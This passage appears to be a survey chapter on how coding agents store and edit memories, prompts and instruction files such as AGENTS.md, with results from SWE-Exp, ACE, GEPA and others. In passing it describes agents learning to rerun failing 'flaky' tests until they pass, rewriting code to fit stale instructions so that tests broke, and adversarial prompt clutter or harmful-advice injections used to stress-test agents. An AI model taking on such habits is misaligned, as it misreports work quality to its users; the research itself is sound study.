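SWE-Exp had two advantages in this test that a working agent would lack. The benchmark supplied correct patches, which the system used to label attempts and which appear in some of its lessons. The researchers also collected the trajectories in advance by running SWE-Search, so no lesson influenced the attempts that produced other lessons. They did exclude experiences from later issues in the same repository to avoid leaking answers. The results are therefore decent evidence that distilled experience can help, but they cannot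 show what happens when an agent's earlier lessons influence the attempts that produce later ones.

### Memory built from a project's history

A repository already records past work in its commits, which are changes saved by developers, each with a short message. *Improving Code Localization with Repository Memory* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gave an agent access to the 7,000 commits before each issue, along with linked bug reports and model-written summaries of the 200 most frequently edited files. Unlike in SWE-Exp, the agent gets search tools and decides when to use them, what to search for and which commits to open in full.

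One of their examples is a Django bug in which a generated program lacked some import statements. Without memory, the agent followed function calls from file to file and stopped before it reached the source of the bug. Searching the commit messages for "migration" and "import" brings up several related repairs, and the stored summary of the faulty file includes the fact that it manages import statements.

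The researchers measured localisation, or finding the files that need to change. On SWE-bench Verified, the agent's top five files included all the right ones for 76.5% of problems, up from 71.6%. On SWE-bench-live, a newer set, the share rose from 63.1% to 66.2%. An agent that finds the right file may still write a bad patch, so these gains may not fully carry over to the number of issues solved.

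The benefit of memory depended heavily on the search method. On the Django problems, the agent scored 72.3% without memory, 73.6% when it searched by embeddings, and 79.7% when it searched by keywords with BM25, a standard ranking formula that gives more weight to rare words. Both searches used the same commits. Wang and colleagues suggest that embeddings blur similar names with different roles, such as `MigrationWriter` and `OperationWriter`, while a keyword search keeps them distinct.

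The memory also lowered accuracy from 67.4% to 54.3% on the repositories with the shortest histories. That group had only 46 problems, so the drop amounts to six problems, but it fits the researchers' view that irrelevant search results distracted the agent in the cases where it failed. Zhou and colleagues mention a similar case, CTIM-Rover, which added general and project-specific memories to an existing repair agent and did not outperform the agent without them. Its developers also attributed this to distracting material.

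Because people wrote the commits, this memory alone does not make the agent self-modifying. The agent becomes self-modifying once its own patches enter the history. MemCoder, described in *Your Code Agent Can Grow Alongside You with Structured Memory* (2026), similarly starts from human commits, then adds new solutions to memory after a person validates them.

### What to add and what to delete

Maintenance of a memory $M_t$ comes down to removing some items $D_t$ and writing others $W_t$:

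$$\tilde{M}_{t+1} = (M_t \setminus D_t) \cup W_t$$

Merging replaces several items with one, and retirement removes an item without replacing it. Many systems do neither. Zhou and colleagues list eleven coding systems whose main asset is memory. They could confirm deletion in only three and revision in four. For SWE-Exp, Repository Memory and MemCoder, they could confirm only additions.

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough comparison of these choices. It tests three agents, mostly with the small model GPT-4o-mini. EHRAgent writes code to answer clinicians' questions about health records, AgentDriver predicts the path a car should take, and the CIC-IoT Agent classifies attacks on networked devices. Each agent stores past tasks paired with its outputs, rather than rules inferred from them, and retrieves one to four of these pairs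 as examples for a new task.

All the agents began with 100 or 180 records. The researchers then compared four policies for adding more over the next 1,200 to 2,392 tasks. The fixed-memory policy added nothing, and "add all" added everything. The coarse check used a language model to judge which outputs were good. The strict check compared each output with the right answer, to simulate a careful human reviewer.

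| Addition policy | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed memory | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Add all | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Coarse check | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Strict check | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Agents did worse when they stored everything than when they stored nothing new, and the difference was clear for two of them. With the strict check, the same agents kept improving over the run. The coarse check, which relied on a language model's judgement, nearly doubled EHRAgent's score but left AgentDriver scoring lower than it did with a fixed memory.

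Xiong and colleagues attribute these differences to what they call experience-following, in which an agent's output tends to resemble the stored output when the retrieved task closely resembles the current one. They measured input and output similarity separately. For EHRAgent, they compared questions by their embeddings and programs with a tool that detects plagiarised code. As memory grew and the search found closer matches, the agent's outputs also became more similar to the stored ones. The same happened with the larger models GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

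The correlation does not prove that the agent copies, because similar questions often have similar answers. Experiments on AgentDriver provide better evidence. In the error-free comparison, the agent retrieved the same records for each task, but the researchers replaced its earlier outputs in those records with correct ones. From the start, the agent performed better with the correct outputs. Under "add all" and the coarse check, the gap widened during the run. Under the strict check, it narrowed, and after roughly 2,000 tasks the agent did slightly better with its own selected outputs than with the correct ones.

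In another test, the researchers added random noise to the paths in AgentDriver's initial memory and then kept that memory fixed. Performance dropped quickly within 500 tasks. Since the agent couldn't add to its memory, the drop came from following bad examples rather than from accumulating new errors. For errors to propagate, the agent must also store a new mistake and retrieve it in a later task. The widening gap under "add all" is consistent with this. An agent can acquire unsafe habits in the same way, which a later section covers.

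The deletion experiments used two rules. The first deletes records that the agent has rarely retrieved in a recent period, which for EHRAgent meant records with no retrievals in 200 tasks. The second deletes records retrieved at least five times if the tasks they were retrieved for turned out badly on average. The researchers tried each rule alone and both together, and judged results with the same check they used when adding records.

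| Check | Deletion policy | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | None | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |
| Strict | Rarely retrieved | 39.0% | 50.9% | 61.8% |
| Strict | Poor results | 42.7% | 51.8% | 67.7% |
| Strict | Both | 42.9% | 49.8% | 63.5% |
| Coarse | None | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Coarse | Rarely retrieved | 30.3% | 36.4% | 59.6% |
| Coarse | Poor results | 32.0% | 34.0% | 53.1% |
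| Coarse | Both | 29.5% | 35.6% | 53.8% |

Deleting rarely used records saved a lot of space at little cost. EHRAgent's memory shrank from 1,012 records to 302 under the strict check, and its score did not suffer. Deleting records with poor results helped all three agents when the judge knew the right answers. When the judge was a language model, the same rule cost the CIC-IoT Agent more than seven points, presumably because it threw out good records. (The paper's formula for the combined policy would delete only records that meet both conditions. But the combined policy left fewer records than either rule alone, so the experiments probably deleted records that met either one.)

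Some of the deleted records were not obviously wrong and closely matched new tasks, but the agent's outputs differed considerably from the stored ones, so the records gave it little guidance. The paper calls this misaligned experience replay. A similarity search cannot detect such records because they do resemble the new tasks. Only the results of the tasks that used them reveal the problem.

### How a deleted rule can return

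A deletion rule removes an item from the store but leaves the work that the agent did under its influence. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou describe how an error can come back from that work. They write the path as

$$s_{\text{parent}} \rightarrow e_j \rightarrow H \rightarrow s_{\text{candidate}}$$

A stored rule $s_{\text{parent}}$ enters the context and affects how the agent carries out a task, producing the trajectory $e_j$. Later the agent infers a new rule $s_{\text{candidate}}$ from a set of past trajectories $H$ that includes $e_j$. The old rule can influence the new one even if the agent doesn't see the old rule again, because $e_j$ shows the behaviour it led to.

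In the online shop, the note "tests here are flaky, rerun them" would leave behind dozens of trajectories in which a test failed, the agent reran it, and the task ended with a pass. If a developer then deleted the note, the agent would still find these apparent successes when it next searched its past work for lessons, and it might well conclude that rerunning failed tests is good practice in this project. In error propagation, the agent retrieves and reuses a stored mistake, whereas in error reproduction it infers the mistake again from work that the mistake shaped.

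The paper sets this out formally. If a cleanup removes the rules $R$ from the store $S$ and leaves the trajectories $M$ alone, then

$$S^+ = S^- \setminus R, \qquad M^+ = M^-$$

where the minus and plus signs mark the state before and after. Even a cleanup that also finds every rule derived from the original leaves trajectories from which the agent could derive it again. That does not make the return inevitable. For a single attempt to infer a new rule, the chance that the error gets back into the store by this path is

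$$q\,\alpha\,\eta$$

Here $q$ is the chance that the agent draws on a trajectory made under a bad rule, $\alpha$ is the chance that the new rule is then also bad, and $\eta$ is the chance that the memory accepts it. Filtering the trajectories lowers $q$, and a good gate lowers $\eta$. The formula covers one step and does not imply that errors multiply over time.

The evidence that this happens in practice is correlational. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou traced which stored rules were in context when the agent produced the trajectories from which each new rule was inferred. They flagged a rule as bad if tasks that retrieved it succeeded at least five percentage points less often than tasks that did not. In most of six settings, rules with a flagged ancestor were more likely to be flagged themselves, by as much as 55 percentage points. But a rule retrieved mainly for hard tasks would be flagged even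 if it caused no failures, and so would later rules inferred from those tasks. Wang and colleagues also give no group sizes for these figures and acknowledge that nobody has checked the figures against the underlying logs.

A small controlled test shows how a procedure's content immediately affects an agent's performance. Researchers gave an agent useful and deliberately wrong versions of the same procedures on 30 tasks from AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate everyday apps. It solved 23% of the tasks with no procedures, 40% with the useful ones and 20% with the wrong ones. The difference between 23% and 20% is about one task, so the test is stronger evidence that useful procedures help than that wrong ones hurt. The test also ended before the agent could infer anything from the resulting trajectories.

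### Guidance that lasts for one task

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou propose a design they call Anti-Persistence, in which the agent stores trajectories and outcomes but never the rules inferred from them. For each new task, the agent retrieves relevant past attempts and may write guidance from them, which it discards after one use.

The agent chooses among four ways to use the records. It can read them directly, extract patterns of action from successes, work out a broader strategy from successes, or write warnings based on failures. To decide, it looks up as many as ten similar past tasks and scores each option $\mu$ by

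$$\hat{r}(\mu) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_\mu}}$$

The first term is the option's average reward on those tasks, weighted toward the most similar and most recent ones. The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, minus a small penalty if the option needed an extra model call. The second term gives a bonus to options with few trials. In it, $N$ is the number of tasks looked up and $n_\mu$ is the number of those that used the option.

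The paper illustrates this with a made-up household task of heating an egg and putting it on the dining table. Of ten similar tasks, two used warnings, with a weighted success rate of 0.85. After a penalty of 0.20 and a bonus of 0.54, warnings score 1.19, compared with 0.48 to 0.84 for the other three options. The agent then reads three failures. In one it tried to heat a tomato it was not holding, in another it put a potato on the table before heating it, and in the third it searched the cupboards for the microwave. It turns these into three warnings and completes the task, then discards the warnings and stores only the new trajectory and the outcome in memory.

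The main experiments covered ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, the online shopping tasks of WebShop, and the elementary science tasks of ScienceWorld. None of them involves a repository. Three models each went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks, and after each round the researchers froze the memory and tested the agent on held-out tasks. The final success rates, averaged over the nine combinations of model and environment, were:

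| What the agent keeps | Held-out success |
|---|---|
| Trajectories, with guidance discarded after use | 59.9% |
| Trajectories only | 53.5% |
| Abstractions only | 49.0% |
| Trajectories and abstractions | 49.3% |

Anti-Persistence also needed the fewest model calls on average. An agent with no memory averaged about 41%, so even the stored abstractions helped overall. But adding them to the trajectories lowered the average by about four points.

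These designs differ in several ways at once. In a narrower comparison, both versions of the agent could write guidance for the current task, and the only difference was whether they stored it afterwards.

| Model | Environment | Discarded | Stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout | ALFWorld | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout | WebShop | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | ALFWorld | 96.0% | 92.7% |
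| Qwen3-Coder-Next | WebShop | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Discarding the guidance scored higher than keeping it in all four cases, by a wide margin for the Llama model. This is better evidence against keeping the guidance than the averages are, but it does not show why keeping it lowers scores. The model could be repeating past errors, or the old guidance could fit the new task poorly or draw attention away from better material.

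Checking the rules before storing them helped only in part. When a stronger model, GPT-5.5, screened new rules on WebShop, success rose from 38.7% to 46.0% for the memory that kept only abstractions. But adding a fixed set of the approved rules to Anti-Persistence reduced its success from 56.0% to 44.0%. Apparently, even approved rules can hurt an agent that already has guidance written for its task.

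SWE-Exp stores abstractions and gains from them, which only appears to conflict with this result. It built its store in a single pass, with correct patches to learn from, and it rewrites the chosen lesson for each issue. Both systems tailor their guidance to the task, but in SWE-Exp's experiment, unlike in the other system, stored lessons could not influence the trajectories that produced new ones.

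Software projects may also reward persistence more than household tasks do. The right command for running Django's tests stays the same for years, and an agent that discards its note about `runtests.py` has to recover the command from old trajectories every time. The paper acknowledges that its design gives up the benefit of reusing reliable knowledge, and that discarded guidance can still affect later work because it shapes the trajectories the agent records. A sensible compromise for a coding agent might be to keep facts that a command can verify and discard general advice, though these experiments did not test that.

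### Rewriting the retrieval layer

The searches of Django's history differed by six percentage points, although they used the same stored commits. An agent can therefore change its behaviour considerably by changing how it searches, without editing its notes.

The smallest change is to an item's score. Some memory systems already do this by raising a note's score after each successful task, which is how they fall into the memory-reward trap described earlier. An agent can also rewrite the index. Zhou and colleagues describe Libra, which adds a hierarchy of catalogue pages to a repository, tests whether a model can find things with them, and rewrites the pages after failed searches. The catalogues stay in the repository, so other models can use them too.

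Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses*, make the selection rule itself editable. Their system, Recuris, has a memory with four parts:

$$\mathcal{M}_k = (\mathcal{E}_k, \mathcal{W}_k, \rho_k, C_k)$$

The system stores skills in $\mathcal{E}_k$. $\mathcal{W}_k$ defines its working memory, a running list of the task's goals that marks each as pending, done or blocked. The invocation policy $\rho_k$ sets when the system retrieves a skill and what it searches by. The checkers in $C_k$ let the system mark a goal as done only if a tool call's result supports it.

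On customer-service tasks, for example, the policy triggers retrieval when the agent drafts a call that would change the shop's database. The harness holds the call back, supplies the skill stored for that tool, and lets the agent draft the call again. An edit to $\rho_k$ could change when retrieval happens or make it search by something other than the tool's name.

A separate agent that never changes, the Meta-Agent, makes the edits. It reads the records of failed runs and assigns each failure to the part of memory where a repair seems most likely to help. For example, it assigns a false statement in a skill to $\mathcal{E}_k$ and a good skill that arrived too late to $\rho_k$. It edits only the part blamed for each failure, so a round that deals with several failures may change several parts. It copies the remaining parts unchanged. The new memory replaces the old one only if it passes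 a gate.

Repairing a memory depends on identifying the part at fault, so Yu and colleagues planted known faults in a working memory and asked a model to locate them. Always naming the same part would have been correct 33.3% of the time. The model was correct 13.0% of the time when given only the outcome of the task, 37.0% with the ordinary trajectory, and 64.8% with a structured record that also listed the state of the goals, the skills retrieved and the checkers' decisions at every step.

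Retrieval faults were the hardest to find. The model identified none of them from the outcome or the ordinary trajectory, and only 38.9% with the structured record. When a search misses a useful note, the transcript shows only an agent working without it, whereas a false note's text is in the context, where someone can notice it.

An edit to the retrieval rule can also keep good notes from reaching the agent. In one series of edits, the second-round version supplied skills 18.5 times per task on average and reached 64.8% success on held-out tasks. The fourth-round version supplied none on any of the 86 tasks, and success fell to 57.8%, which the test could not distinguish from the 54.1% reached with the starting memory. Without the retrieval counts, this drop could have been mistaken for a decline in the quality of the skills.

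Recuris's successes came on tasks with shared tools and policies. On the retail tasks of τ²-Bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations, the model whose failures were used to build the memory improved from 58.1% to 81.4%. Claude Opus 5, which played no part in building the memory, improved from 72.4% to 87.9%. An ablation suggests that stored experience contributed little of this directly. Skills alone added 2.0 points, within the margin of error, while the working memory alone added 23.9. The agent scored 65.6% when it saw every skill at every turn and decided when to use them, 82.0% with the working memory and no skills, and 83.6% when the same skills were supplied only at the moment of a relevant call.

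The results on command-line work were much weaker. In thirteen runs on Terminal-Bench 2.1, whose tasks have little in common, the system found no edit that passed its gate. The researchers then let it adapt its memory between attempts at the same task. With up to four attempts per task, it solved 53 of 87 tasks this way, compared with 51 when it retried with the initial memory. Bugs in one repository have more in common than Terminal-Bench tasks do, so a maintenance agent might benefit more, but these experiments did not include one.

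### Whether frequent retrieval entrenches an item

A note that the agent retrieves often has more chances to shape its work, and some systems also protect it for that reason. The rule of Xiong and colleagues that deletes rarely used records lets a bad record survive as long as the search keeps finding it. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, one of the systems for comparison scores each skill by

$$\frac{n_{\text{succ}}}{n} \cdot \ln(1+n)$$

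and regularly deletes the lowest-scoring fifth of those it has used at least three times. Here $n$ counts how often the skill was in context and $n_{\text{succ}}$ how many of those tasks succeeded (the paper adds a tiny constant to $n$ to avoid dividing by zero). A skill with a 60% success rate over five uses scores about 1.1. One with a 40% success rate over fifty uses scores about 1.6 and is safer from deletion. The logarithm is there to avoid trusting a skill on the strength of one or two lucky tasks, which is reasonable, but it also favours whatever the search has been picking.

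Experience-following can also entrench a record's content, even if the record itself is later deleted. If the agent imitates a record and stores the result, the memory holds two similar records, and the next similar task may retrieve both. A later cleanup that deletes the first leaves the second.

Frequent retrieval can also expose a bad record. Xiong and colleagues' other rule evaluates a record only after five retrievals, so it can catch a harmful record that the agent uses every day but may never remove one retrieved twice a year. This works only if the judge is reliable and can identify which record was responsible. EHRAgent reads four records at a time, and the result counts for or against all four.

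Measurements so far only indirectly address whether a bad record lasts longer because the agent used it early. Xiong and colleagues found that agents lost little by deleting records they rarely used, so the frequently used ones seem to provide most of the benefit. In Yu and colleagues' system, eight accepted updates added 51 skills to memory, revised two and deleted none, and 17 pairs of near-duplicates remained. Removing the largest skill from one version, or all of its procedural skills, barely changed the results. Such redundancy protects the agent if it loses a good skill, but it could also preserve a bad habit after somebody deletes one copy.

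An item's popularity is hard to separate from its merit in such records, because a search also tends to pick useful items often. A direct test would randomly withhold an item from some of the tasks for which the search had chosen it, then compare the results, and the notes the agent later stored, with those from the tasks where the item was kept.

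## Prompts and instruction files that the agent edits

An instruction file such as `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md` reaches the model in every session, whereas a stored note has to be found by a search. Any line in the file, helpful or harmful, is therefore present for every task until somebody removes it. The same is true of a system prompt, the standing instructions that a harness gives the model before the user's request.

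### A file after several rounds of editing

*How to build self-improving coding agents* (Ma, 2026) describes the simplest form of self-editing. When the agent does something wrong, Ma tells it what it should have done, and the agent writes the correction into `AGENTS.md`. Ma also uses the file to tell the agent to update its map of the code whenever it finds the map is stale. In one project, the agent used the map to go straight to an obscure piece of code that had previously taken it five or six searches to find.

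Suppose the online shop starts with this invented file:

```
# Shop
- Run the stock tests with `pytest tests/stock`.
- Store prices as whole cents.
- If the user corrects you, add the correction here.
```

A few months later it might look like this:

```
# Shop
- Run the stock tests with `pytest tests/stock`.
- Store prices as whole cents.
- If the user corrects you, add the correction here.
- Use `uv run python`, not `python`.
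- Tests here are flaky, rerun them.
- Add a line to CHANGELOG.md for every change.
- Do not list test changes in CHANGELOG.md.
- Run the full test suite before you finish.
- The full suite takes 25 minutes. Run only the tests you need.
- Never edit `shop/legacy/`.
```

Each line was added for a sensible reason. The one about `uv`, a tool that manages Python projects, prevents a failed command in most sessions. But the agent now reads the note about flaky tests on every task, and the two lines about the full suite contradict each other. The first line is also wrong now, because somebody has moved the stock tests to another folder. People are afraid to delete the last line because nobody remembers what happened in `shop/legacy/`.

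### What agents do with a wrong line

Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file conflicted with the code. In one, the instruction was to report messages with `print`, but every existing module used `logging`. Claude Code and Codex CLI then added a feature to each project, and 90.1% of their choices followed the file. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. Codex CLI rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and in 17 of those the project's original tests failed.

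Xu and Wu attribute this to how the two sources reach the model. The harness delivers the file as an instruction and the code as tool output, and developers train models to put instructions above tool output so that text hidden in a web page cannot take control of an agent. When Xu and Wu added one sentence to the user's own instruction file, giving existing code precedence over documentation, the share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4% and the rewrites stopped. This result fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because an agent that simply does as it is told would react the same way.

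If they are right, an agent that reads a test log and writes a guess about it into `AGENTS.md` turns tool output into an instruction, and later sessions will give the guess more weight than the log had.

A bad line can still be harmless in most tasks. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) tested three outdated lines from real repositories. Two models worked on bug fixes with each line left stale, corrected or removed, for a total of 732 runs. One line gave the command `pytest tests/ifds` after the tests had moved, and the agents followed it in 78 of 80 runs. Another line pointed to an old code location, but the agents never went there because no task required it.

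The agents fixed the bug in nearly every run, so a benchmark that counts solved tasks would not have revealed the problem. Claude Sonnet 5.5 needed about two more tool calls per run with the stale command than with the correct one, an increase of a third. In 19 of its 40 runs with the stale command, its first check of the fix ran no tests. The agents often shortened the test output with a second command, which finished normally, so the harness reported success. No agent corrected the stale line, so it would still be there in the next session. Deleting the line didn't save Sonnet any work, because it then had to work out how to run the tests.

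### Context collapse

Asking a model to rewrite a messy file can make the agent less accurate. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested Dynamic Cheatsheet, an earlier system in which a model rewrites all its notes as it works through a series of tasks, on the everyday-app tasks of AppWorld. After 60 steps, the notes came to 18,282 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model compressed the notes to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent had scored with no notes.

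Zhang and colleagues call this context collapse. It happens because a model that has to reproduce a long text tends to summarise it, and the next rewrite starts from the summary alone. They report only one case, so it is unclear how often such sudden collapses occur. They also describe a milder tendency, brevity bias, in which repeated optimisation settles on short, generic prompts. In earlier work on generating tests, for example, the optimised prompts kept converging on "Create unit tests to ensure methods behave as expected".

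### ACE: many small edits

Agentic Context Engineering, or ACE, is the method that Zhang and colleagues propose instead. It stores the context as a list of separate bullets. Each has an identifier, a short text, and two counters for how often it helped or did harm. An update goes as follows:

1. The generator, a model with the current list in its context, attempts a task and marks the bullets that were useful or misleading.
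2. The reflector, a second model call, reads the trajectory and extracts lessons from what worked and what failed. It can revise these lessons over several rounds.
3. The curator, a third call, turns the lessons into a few new or changed bullets.
4. Ordinary code merges these into the list and leaves every other bullet as it was.
5. From time to time, the system compares the bullets by their embeddings and removes near-duplicates.

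In the shop's file, correcting the line about flaky tests would change only that line and could not accidentally delete the other nine.

On AppWorld, ACE raised the average score of an agent running on DeepSeek-V3.1 from 42.4% to 59.4% when it learned from training tasks with known answers, and to 57.2% without the answers. In an ablation on the easier half of the test, the agent scored 53.3% without ACE, 56.9% when ACE rewrote the whole context each time, and 70.3% when ACE made small, itemised edits. All three roles used the same model, so the gains did not come from a stronger model's advice.

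ACE could work without answers to check against on AppWorld because it could learn from code that failed to run. It did worse where such feedback was missing. On FiNER, a test of labelling terms in financial reports, the model scored 70.7% without ACE and 67.3% with ACE learning as it went without answers.

Zhang and colleagues also replaced the reflector with one instructed to give harmful advice. When it intervened at every step, the FiNER score fell to 66.7%. When it intervened at every fifth step, the score was 76.1%, close to the 78.3% ACE reached without interference. That is reassuring, but ACE had correct answers to learn from in the other four steps, and an agent working in a repository often doesn't have them.

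ACE's long list more than doubled the input tokens per task on AppWorld, from about 172,000 to 366,000. Most of this text is the same from call to call, so a provider can cache it and charge less for it. In a test with GPT-5.1, 91.8% of the input came from the cache. Caching does not shorten the context the model has to work with.

### GEPA: many versions of one prompt

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, keep a pool of complete prompts and test each new one before it joins. GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto) works on any system that runs on one or more prompts and has a way to score the results. It divides the available tasks into a feedback set and a selection set, then proceeds as follows:

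1. Put the original system into the pool and score it on every selection task.
2. Choose a candidate from the pool.
3. Run it on a few feedback tasks and record the trajectories, the scores and any text from the evaluation, such as compiler errors.
4. Give all this to a model, which works out what went wrong and rewrites one of the candidate's prompts.
5. Run the new version on the same few tasks, and discard it unless it scores higher.
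6. Add a successful version to the pool and score it on every selection task.
7. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out, then return the candidate with the highest average on the selection tasks.

The choice in step 2 depends on individual tasks rather than the average. For each selection task, GEPA finds the best score so far and keeps the candidates that achieved it. It drops any candidate that another one dominates, meaning that the other does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. From the rest it draws at random, in proportion to the number of tasks each one leads. Take three invented candidates:

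| Candidate | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.67 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.63 |

GEPA picks A with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3. It never picks C, because C leads on no task, even though C has a higher average than B. A search that always started from the highest average would keep rewriting A and might never use whatever makes B good at the third task. On four benchmarks with the small model Qwen3 8B, always starting from the highest average raised the average score from 48.8 to 54.9, while GEPA's rule raised it to 61.3.

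Across six benchmarks, mostly of question answering, mathematics and following instructions, GEPA raised Qwen3 8B's average score from 45.2 to 54.9. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that changes the model's weights, reached 48.9 with 24,000 runs per benchmark, while GEPA used roughly 1,800 to 7,100. GRPO did better on one set of competition mathematics problems, scoring 38.0 to GEPA's 32.0. The prompts GEPA tuned on Qwen3 8B also raised GPT-4.1 Mini's score from 53.0 to 62.0, compared with 65.2 for prompts tuned on GPT-4.1 Mini itself.

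GEPA rewrites a whole prompt at a time, but the risk of context collapse is limited because a new prompt enters the pool only if it beats its parent on the feedback tasks, and the parent stays in the pool either way. ACE merges its bullets without such a test, so it uses only about a fifth of GEPA's input tokens during adaptation on AppWorld, but a bad bullet takes effect at once.

Promptbreeder, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, was a well-known predecessor of GEPA. Like GEPA, it had a model vary a population of prompts and kept the ones that scored better. It also varied the instructions that told the model how to vary the prompts, so the method of improvement could itself improve. This made it more recursive than GEPA or ACE, whose own instructions stay fixed. More recently, researchers have assigned the revisions to coding agents, which can read many files and make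 selective edits. *AT-AT* (2026), which uses a coding agent to tune tools, outperformed GEPA.

### Files that keep growing

Many instruction files never change after they are created, but those that people and agents edit tend to grow. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) traced 247,694 instructions through the histories of 1,867 repositories. The number of instructions in the average file grew by 226% over its lifetime, and the median file ended with 39.

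Chakrabarti attributes this to people and agents forgetting why they added an instruction. Adding a line is easy, but deleting one safely requires knowing what it prevents. Testing by removing one line at a time is not enough, because two lines may prevent the same mistake, and each then looks useless while the other is in place. A complete check would have to try every subset, which means 1,024 versions for the shop's ten lines and about 550 billion for 39.

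The paper turns this into a simple model. An instruction of age $a$, counted in commits, has a chance of deletion at the next commit of about

$$h(a) \approx e^{-ba}\,s(a)$$

where $e^{-ba}$ is the chance that somebody can still recover the reason for it and $s(a)$ is the chance that it is surplus. Since the first factor shrinks so quickly, the chances of deletion over all future commits add up to a finite total, and some fraction $S_\infty$ of instructions is never deleted. If each commit adds $A$ instructions, the expected size of the file after $t$ commits is roughly

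$$A\,S_\infty\,t$$

so it grows in a straight line without limit. Fitted to the histories, the model gives reasons a half-life of 3.1 commits and puts the share of instructions that nobody will ever delete at 74.5%.

Nobody observed the forgetting directly. Older instructions might survive because they are the useful ones. Chakrabarti tested one version of that explanation and found a poor fit, but commit histories alone can't rule it out.

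In one experiment, a model maintained a prompt for a second model, which had to meet hidden requirements such as an exact number of paragraphs. The maintainer learned only which kinds of requirement had failed. In one condition, it could attach a comment to each instruction explaining the reason for it, and the harness removed these comments before the second model saw the prompt. After 51 rounds, the prompts without comments had 211.3% more instructions than a reference set, while those with comments had 1.4% more. The second model met only 44.0% of the requirements with either kind of prompt, so the comments kept the prompts short but did not make them more effective. In a shorter test without comments, stronger maintainers produced more excess instructions. The excess was 68% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 572% for Claude Opus 5.

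People and agents often deal with an overgrown file by replacing most of it at once. Such rewrites accounted for 67.2% of all removed instructions. Among 52 files that Chakrabarti followed through a first rewrite, the median file lost 73.1% of its instructions and then grew faster than before. The rewrites may also remove important lines. In a small test on 11 real files, the maintainers' rewrites cut the average from 111 instructions to 27, and the share of instructions that a model satisfied on related tasks fell from 42.1% to 37.5%. An agent with reconstructed comments cut the average only to 92, and the share satisfied rose to 44.2%.

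These results seem to conflict with ACE's argument that models do better with long, detailed contexts. Chakrabarti's adaptation of ACE for maintaining binding coding conventions produced longer prompts than the method with comments and met fewer requirements, 28.3% against 35.7%, in a single run of six rounds. This may be because ACE's bullets are advice that the model can ignore when it doesn't apply, while a convention such as "add a line to CHANGELOG.md for every change" applies to every task.

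Text that contains no instructions can also hurt a model's performance. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to look for prompt additions that would lower a model's score without contradicting the task. A prompt with stray facts about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on competition mathematics from 76% to 10%. They were searching for the worst case, so ordinary clutter is probably much less harmful.

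### Whether instruction files help

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, compared agents with no instruction file, with a file that the agent's model had generated, and with the file that the project's developers had written. They ran four combinations of agent and model on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, whose repositories had no such files, and on CTXBench, a new set of 138 tasks from 12 repositories that did. The changes relative to having no file were, on average:

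| Tasks | File | Success rate | Steps per task | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | Model-written | −0.5% | +2.5 | +20% |
| CTXBench | Model-written | −2% | +3.9 | +23% |
| CTXBench | Developer-written | +2.4% | +3.3 | +19% |

None of the changes in success was statistically significant, though the gap between developer-written and model-written files was. (Other papers often cite a drop of about 3% for model-written files, which is larger than the figures in the revised paper.)

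The agents did follow the files. They ran `uv` 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which explains much of the cost. Most files included an overview of the repository, but the overviews did not help agents reach the relevant code sooner. Files written by stronger models were no better overall.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) repeated the comparison with newer models on 17 tasks from three repositories. Claude Code passed 53.3% of its runs without a file and 55.6% with one, while Codex passed 58.8% without and 56.9% with. A test this small would miss even a 30-point difference almost half the time. The near misses are more useful, because they show agents failing by introducing a bug or choosing the wrong design, which no fact in the file would have prevented.

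Other work is more favourable. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) found that with a file in place, median completion time fell from 98.6 to 70.3 seconds and mean output tokens fell by 20%. Much of the token saving seems to have come from a few runs with very high token use. Khatri saw how such savings can arise in a repository whose file warned that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With the warning, Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 2.4 times per task instead of 3.7 and finished about ten minutes sooner. The comparison covered only five tasks, and Codex showed no such effect.

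None of these comparisons tested a file that an agent had improved through experience. Gloaguen and colleagues generated their model-written files with a single command that surveys the repository, before the agent had made any mistakes there. *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) comes closer, with a procedure that repeatedly tests a guidance file on made-up bug-fix tasks, finds where the guidance fails, and patches it, all without agentic reasoning during the tuning. Agents with the refined guidance resolved more real issues, so the null results may reflect how people and models usually write these files more than the limits of what such files can do.

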